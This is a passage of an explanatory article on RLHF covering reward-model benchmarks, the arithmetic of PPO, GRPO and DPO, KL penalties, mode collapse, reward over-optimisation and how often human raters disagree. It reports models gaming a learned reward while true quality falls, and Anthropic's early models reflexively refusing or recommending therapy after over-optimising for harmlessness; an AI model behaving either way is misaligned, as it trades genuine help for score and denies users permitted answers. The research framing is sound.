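Other tests use prompts with an answer that can be checked. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model usually has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best model tested was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 84.1, and Fein and colleagues still listed it as the leader in 2026.

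| Area | What the reward model has to do | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Find the answer that addresses the question | 98.4 |
| Safety | Find the answer that correctly complies or refuses | 96.7 |
| Factuality | Find the answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Ties | Score all correct answers above wrong ones, without large gaps between the correct ones | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
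| Precise instructions | Find the answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |

The high safety score shows that the reward model handles clear cases well. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept that part of the test conservative where people might disagree about what a model should do, so it is designed to avoid cases like a borderline question about medication on which raters split 70 to 30.

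### Why accuracy is an imperfect guide to training

Malik and colleagues also tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt (here, 16) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reward models that did better on the benchmark tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

The results differed for reinforcement learning. In tests of 17 reward models with an algorithm called PPO, those with very low benchmark scores produced poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they had been built from a different language model than the one being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues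 trained language models with several reward models and had the public vote on the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models.

This is partly because a benchmark tests reward models on a fixed set of answers, mostly from other models, while in training the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes. Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do no harm to training and a few even help. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved the match between benchmark scores and training results, though the match often remained weak.

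The size of the gaps between scores also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it. Suppose a reward model gives nonsense a score of −1 and gives the three answers a language model tends to write 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but training with it would push the language model only weakly towards the best of the three. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training slows down as the variance of the scores on the model's likely answers shrinks. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the proven minimum time for a given improvement is ten times longer. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps can therefore produce faster progress. The best choice of reward model also depends on which language model is being trained, because another language model might tend to write answers whose scores vary more. Parts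 of the proof use a simplified language model, but experiments with real ones of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it.

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can lead to opposite training outcomes. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models that had similar accuracy as reward models, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. One trained model kept improving on separate tests of general ability, coding and following instructions, while the other's performance collapsed.

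Developers still need to check the trained language model after correcting a known bias in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from a reward model's scores and trained a small language model on the result. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere, and none of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the evidence needed to tell. They advise training at least two language models with the corrected scores and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in what they write. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of the top-ranked reward model and fitting a new one to suit the language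 model in training, rather than simply downloading the top-ranked one.

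## How the reward model changes the language model's behaviour

The final stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning, uses the reward model's scores to change how the language model behaves. The result depends on the scores and on how much the developer lets the language model change from the version that entered this stage.

### One training step

In the earlier ibuprofen example, answer A gives the dose and answer B refers the user to a pharmacist. The raters' 70-to-30 vote put A's score 0.85 above B's. Suppose the scores are about 0.42 and −0.42, and the language model starts out giving each answer half the time. A real model has countless possible answers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

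1. The language model answers a batch of prompts. It sometimes answers the ibuprofen question with A and sometimes with B.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The training program deducts the KL penalty, β × ln(p/p_ref). Here p is the answer's probability under the model in training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β is a number that the developer chooses.
4. The program subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward that this prompt usually earns. The remainder is the answer's advantage.
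5. The program adjusts the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable.

At the first step, the language model is identical to the reference model, so the penalty is zero. The average reward is also zero, so A has an advantage of 0.42 and B has an advantage of −0.42, and training shifts probability from B to A.

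Now suppose β is 1 and, many steps later, the model gives A 80% of the time. The penalty on A is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, which reduces its reward from 0.42 to −0.05. B is now rarer than under the reference model, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises from −0.42 to 0.49. Because B now has the higher reward, training pushes the model back towards it.

Language models assign probabilities to tokens, so the program calculates the penalty token by token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a set-up in which the penalty applies at every token but the reward model's score counts only at the last one. The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer.

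The baseline is useful because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. If A scored 10.42 and B scored 9.58, each step without a baseline would raise the probability of whichever answer the model happened to write. A would still gain on B in the long run, because its updates would be slightly larger, but progress would be much noisier.

### PPO and clipping

The standard algorithm in early RLHF, including InstructGPT, was proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games. PPO deals with a problem caused by updating a model several times from one batch of answers. OpenAI split each InstructGPT batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and updated the model after each group. By the last update, the model differed slightly from the one that had written the answers, so the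 calculated advantages were slightly less reliable.

For each token, PPO tracks the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training then maximizes

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 50% and has a positive advantage. Once its probability reaches 60%, the ratio is 1.2 and raising it further brings no benefit. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive ends at 40%. Taking the smaller of the two values means that training can still correct a mistake. If updates for other answers have pushed a good token down to 30%, the unclipped value applies and training can raise it again.

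Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a system acting at random scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 averaged 0.82. Training with no limit averaged −0.39, mainly because it failed badly on one task. Penalizing the KL divergence between successive versions of the system averaged 0.74 at best.

Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, but many small moves in the same direction can still take it far from the reference model. Clipping therefore does not replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

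PPO takes its baseline from a value model, another network that uses the prompt and the answer so far to predict how much reward is still to come. PPO therefore needs four networks: the language model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of its reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. They reduced the damage by adding ordinary next-token training to each update, with eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning answers.

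### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, points out that a value model is typically about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO has the language model answer the same prompt several times, 64 in DeepSeekMath's case, and uses the average score as the baseline:

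advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but applies the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of deducting it from the reward. Lambert notes that developers often use far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

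Suppose the model answers the ibuprofen question four times, with three As and one B. The average score is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so each A has an advantage of 0.58 and the B has an advantage of −1.73.

Comparing answers to the same prompt suits reward models, whose scores can't be compared across prompts. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can discard the strength of the raters' preference, turning a marginal preference into a strong training signal. If the raters had split 51 to 49 in favour of A, the scores would be only 0.04 apart, yet in a group of three As and one B, each A would still have an advantage of 0.58 and the B an advantage of −1.73. In practice, other differences between the answers also spread the scores, so a small gap usually has less effect than this.

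### The objective and its optimum

The goal behind the training step is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/p_ref) over the answers that the model in training writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers that the reward model can judge accurately, and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

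The probabilities that achieve this goal have an exact formula:

p*(answer) = p_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_ref × exp(reward/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model's probability for each answer is therefore proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

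The reason is that training can improve the total as long as one answer earns more than another after the penalty. It moves probability towards the better-paid answer, which increases that answer's penalty. The process stops when every answer earns the same, so that

reward − β × ln(p/p_ref) = constant

Solving this for p gives the formula. In the ibuprofen example with β = 1, both answers score 0.09 after the penalty when the model gives A 70% of the time, so further training doesn't change that percentage. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero.

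Developers can't calculate the optimum directly, because finding Z would require listing every possible answer. PPO approaches the optimum by sampling answers, but a training run may stop well short of it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also changes the target, so the formula describes GRPO less exactly.

### How a divided vote becomes near-uniform behaviour

If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the formula raises the raters' odds of 70 to 30 to the power 1/β:

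| β | Odds of A over B | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

At β = 1, the trained model gives each answer in proportion to the number of raters who preferred it. At β = 0.2, it refers the user to a pharmacist in only about one answer in 70, although 30 of the 100 raters preferred that answer.

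Published values of β are often lower still. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 0.05 after trying values from 0.01. Anthropic used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and its researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. These values are not strictly comparable, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. But if a gap in scores corresponds to the raters' odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, then at β = 0.02 even a 51-to-49 vote gives an optimum of 88 to 12.

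The penalty does so little here because the reference model already gives both answers. A model that always gave A would have a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.02, the penalty would be 0.014, far smaller than the reward gap of 0.85. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that, in general, the usual penalty discourages answers that the reference model was unlikely to give, but does not directly penalize the model for dropping answers that the reference model used to give.

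GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety to the training objective itself, so a better training algorithm would not solve it. They show that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, the optimum tends to concentrate its probability on a narrow set of outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences.

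The outcome also depends on the reference model. If it gave A only 1% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.2 would give A 41% of the time, less often than the raters chose it. If it already gave A 70% of the time, the optimum would give A 84% of the time even at β = 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) states more generally that whether the optimum is more concentrated than people's own answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the people.

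Near-uniform behaviour can be reasonable. If 70% of users would rather have the dose, always giving it pleases 70% of them, whereas giving it at random 70% of the time pleases only 58%. But users who want the referral almost never get it, unless something in their prompt distinguishes them. Users also cannot tell from the model's consistent answers that the raters were divided.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the formula for the optimum to give the reward:

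reward = β × ln(p*/p_ref) + β × ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels, which removes the one quantity that nobody could calculate. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × ln(p(winner)/p_ref(winner)) − β × ln(p(loser)/p_ref(loser)))

The developer can calculate this loss by running the language model and the reference model on the two answers. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, and adjusts the model more for pairs it currently ranks the wrong way round.

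DPO trains the language model without a separate reward model, a value model or new answers generated during training. It still needs the raters' comparisons, a reference model and a choice of β. In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue.

A low β has the same effect in DPO. In the ibuprofen example, the loss is lowest when the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.85. With β = 0.2, the difference between the logarithms must then be 4.24, and the model again gives A 98.6% of the time. As with a reward model, if only one rater has judged a pair, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

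### Over-optimisation

A low β magnifies the reward model's errors along with the raters' preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives two of them 49% of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives the third only 2% of the time. That answer's quality is 0.4, but it has an irrelevant feature that the reward model overrates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the three reward scores are 1, 0 and 2:

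| Training | How often the model gives the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 21% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 86% | 1.86 | 0.47 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so mild training helps. With stronger training, the model mostly gives an answer that was once too rare to matter. This is over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality improves and then declines.

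Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and then optimised language models against these smaller models. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero.

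They measured how far a language model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from its starting point. Two curves fitted the gold score, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

In both curves, a larger b means the gains wear off sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching the starting quality at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held with up to 60,000.

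Larger reward models and more comparisons produced higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter language model rose less than that of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues did apply a KL penalty, it had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting model. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

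Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. Some of the learned score is noise, and selecting for noise makes the gains smaller than the reward model predicts. The eventual fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping. The curves do not include any harm from raters' own mistakes, because the gold model always gave the same verdict on the same pair and was right by definition.

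In 2022, Anthropic researchers found signs of over-optimisation in experiments with real human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a language model against one of the reward models. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores than the other.

Some of Anthropic's early models also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model could score very well on harmful requests with a reply like "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn. The rating task made this worse because raters had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply looked like. Training on a larger share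 of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

### What later work changed

Other training methods have since shown the same pattern, in which true quality rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rewards from written lists of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used as a stand-in for the training reward kept rising, to 72%.

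The initial rise is not guaranteed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal questions. As the learned reward increased, accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. The measured KL divergence was still below 0.01. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little to the KL divergence, and this result suggests that a low divergence is weak evidence of safety. On a larger test after training, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

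*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws on a 2025 analysis of methods that select among finished answers. Depending on the reward model's errors, true quality can improve steadily, rise then fall, fall from the start, or fall then recover. Errors are dangerous when they favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Both their theory and their experiments indicate that the largest gain in true quality grows roughly with

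√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving further from the reference model therefore helps only until K is about as large as ln M. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by just 2.3. If the formula held exactly, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the largest possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues' formula explained at least 97% of the variation in peak quality when the gold model's labels were consistent, but for the smallest reward model, a simpler formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when they added random disagreement that reversed about a third of the labels. They tested best-of-n sampling and an approximation of the optimum for reinforcement learning, but did not run PPO or use human raters.

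Repeating RLHF with new comparisons of the partly trained model's answers also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

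## How often raters disagree

Raters disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. The simplest measure of disagreement between people is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is fairly easy to interpret when raters choose between two answers, but it can be very misleading when they label answers as safe or unsafe.

### Agreement rate and kappa

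Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers and flag the unsafe ones. Each flags 15, but they have only five flags in common:

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 5 | 10 |
| First rater passes it | 10 | 75 |

The two raters agree on 80% of the 100 answers, but when one flags an answer, the other flags it only a third of the time. Almost all the agreement comes from the 75 answers that neither flagged. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree with each rater 85% of the time, more often than the raters agree with each other.

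Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both raters flagged 15% of answers at random, they would both flag 2.25% of them (0.15 × 0.15) and both pass 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree 74.5% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

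A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The person who passes everything gets 0.

Kappa depends on how common flags are. If each rater had flagged 50 of the 100 answers and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. A kappa from a dataset full of borderline requests is therefore hard to compare with one from ordinary use, where unsafe answers are rare.

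When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. Raters would agree 73% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires several ratings of each pair. On the ibuprofen question, where 100 raters split 70 to 30, two randomly chosen raters would agree only 58% of the time.

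### Agreement in early RLHF projects

Three studies from 2020 to 2022 reported agreement rates, but they compared different people on different material. The kappas below are approximate and based on 50% agreement by chance.

| People compared | What they judged | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary raters, with each other | Summaries in the training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| The same raters, with researchers | Summaries from one model trained by imitation | 77% | 0.54 |
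| The researchers, with each other | Summaries from the same model | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT's training raters, with each other | Answers to a wide range of requests | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out raters, with each other | Answers to a wide range of requests | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, with researchers | Chatbot answers | 63% | 0.26 |

The figures for summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues. Raters agreed with researchers four points more often than researchers agreed with each other, but that difference is within the margin of error. The difficulty of the comparison mattered more. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same RLHF model. Developers need many such comparisons in later rounds of training,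 so agreement may fall as a project goes on.

Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons that they had discussed with each other. Discussion could therefore resolve much of their disagreement, whether because one of them had missed something or because one gave way. Taking the majority verdict of three raters had a smaller effect, raising agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

InstructGPT's held-out raters, who supplied no training data, agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, even though Ouyang and colleagues had given only the training raters a screening test. Raters can agree because they share a habit, such as preferring the longer answer, so a high agreement rate does not prove that they judged carefully.

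Anthropic's choices about raters partly explain its low 63% agreement rate. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing and conversations, not for agreement with researchers, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for less checking. The figure is based on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

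Ties affect agreement rates too. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, whereas *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) counted them. Its trained in-house raters and a group hired from the general public judged 209 pairs of answers, and could rate the two answers as equally good. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group chose a winner and the other saw a tie. If half of the matching verdicts were ties, the groups agreed on 89% of the pairs where both chose a winner.

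### Datasets with several ratings per item

The early projects usually collected one rating per comparison, so most of their data cannot show which answers people disagreed about. MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, has four ratings for each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the raters came from a pool of 227 people, and that two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a relevant graduate degree judged each pair. After removing very long texts, *ResponseRank* found that 26% of the individual judgements were ties.

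Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

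These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier agreement rates, because more raters mean more chances for someone to disagree. If four raters each had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer, any two of them would agree 73% of the time, but all four would agree only about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was modest even though small differences counted for little.

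HelpSteer2's original release excluded samples with high disagreement, which makes its raters look more consistent than they were. Training often ignores disagreement even when a dataset keeps such samples. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that existing methods typically treat a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one.

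Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was the most common cause, affecting 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Other causes were formatting (20% and 32%), ambiguous requests (20% and 22%) and errors that some raters missed or took less seriously (14% and 24%). A disagreement could have several causes. In MultiPref, 20% involved two answers that both declined the request, but in different ways. These percentages are approximate, because when three of the researchers labelled the causes independently, their kappa was only about 0.6.

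*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the majority choices of MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers were opposite on 29.8% of pairs, under the paper's own rule for combining votes. Yet both groups ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order. Disagreements about particular answers can cancel out over thousands of pairs, so a stable ranking of models does not mean that raters agree about the individual answers a reward model has to learn from.

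Public safety datasets are less informative about ordinary rating work. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) says that DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings from people of varied backgrounds, does not systematically select disputed cases. To build a dataset that does, the researchers had an AI model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. The same 100 American raters scored every request from 0 (a question about Seattle's weather) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking).

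Scores varied most for requests of medium to fairly high harm. Raters were divided, for example, over a request to name the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The overall spread would exaggerate disagreement about everyday requests, because Li and colleagues chose borderline ones. They also asked people to use their own values, so the scores show where opinions differ, not how consistently trained raters apply a developer's written safety rules.

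### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater can also give different scores to the same item, but few datasets can show this because raters seldom see an item twice. Stiennon and colleagues checked whether their raters' standards drifted by including one kind of comparison, a model's summary against a human one, in most batches. Raters preferred the model's summary at a roughly constant rate. However, the rate could stay constant even if individual raters changed their minds, provided the changes in each direction cancelled out.

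Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings may not express a real preference. They looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

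| Dataset | Similar pairs | At least 15 points apart | Median rater's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix gives a much higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and the paper does not explain the difference. Also, in some of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the rater may have noticed a real difference. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the prompts and the chatbot's answers were both identical in only 65.

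The PluriHarms figure has a larger problem. Its 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs the two requests differed in harm. In one, the first request asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases came from raters who gave the more harmful request the higher score, as the researchers thought they should.

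The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent provide a cleaner test. Across 281 cases, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The results varied by subject:

| Subject of both requests | More than 30 points apart | Average score for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
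| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

For the security question, the changes in individual scores almost cancelled out, so averaging over many raters would remove most of the effect. For the reactor request, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding more raters would not correct that. One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

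A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. A non-expert could reasonably find the second reactor request, which mentions maximising power output, less alarming than the first, which mentions rapidly increasing reactivity. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with two further tests of wording. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent requests scores at least 15 points apart.

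### Four types of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting ratings into four types, based on survey research and psychology. They start partly from a 1964 study of public opinion, in which people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost random replies.

- A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no opinion on the matter but answers anyway. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The proposed remedy is to exclude such ratings or give them less weight.
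- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking better questions and interpreting the replies cautiously.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as confusion or inattention. A chatbot merely repeated a user's question, and the same rater scored this 47 one time and 1 the other. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
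- A genuine preference reflects what the rater actually values or likes. It usually survives rewording and the passage of time, though it may waver if the person has not fully made up their mind. These ratings are suitable for training.

They applied the scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model more than once. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves on exact repeats, or how common each type is among ratings in general.

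To assign the labels, the researchers also had to guess what raters were thinking. They assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. But someone might mark down a stock greeting after seeing several livelier ones, which would be a preference, though perhaps not a useful one. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were labelled non-attitudes, largely because of this assumption, yet the researchers treat the pattern as support for their scheme. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an unstable preference can produce the same scores as no preference.

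Other evidence suggests that the scores in PluriHarms are far from random. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it had seen only the group's average scores. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to score high or low, but the improvement would not have been possible if the scores contained no stable information about the person.

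Repeating items would not detect every problem. Two raters may each be perfectly consistent but mean different things by "helpful", for example if one looks for information and the other for emotional support.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

According to the paper, dropping the least consistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests and shifts average scores by 13.2 points, but the paper's details support smaller effects.

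To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random samples of that person's scores. They then split the raters at the median, so "the least consistent raters" were half of the group.

A simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11, or 7.3%. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages, so the effect of dropping the less consistent raters is 11.3%. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average scores. Because the halves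 are equal in size, removing one would move the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

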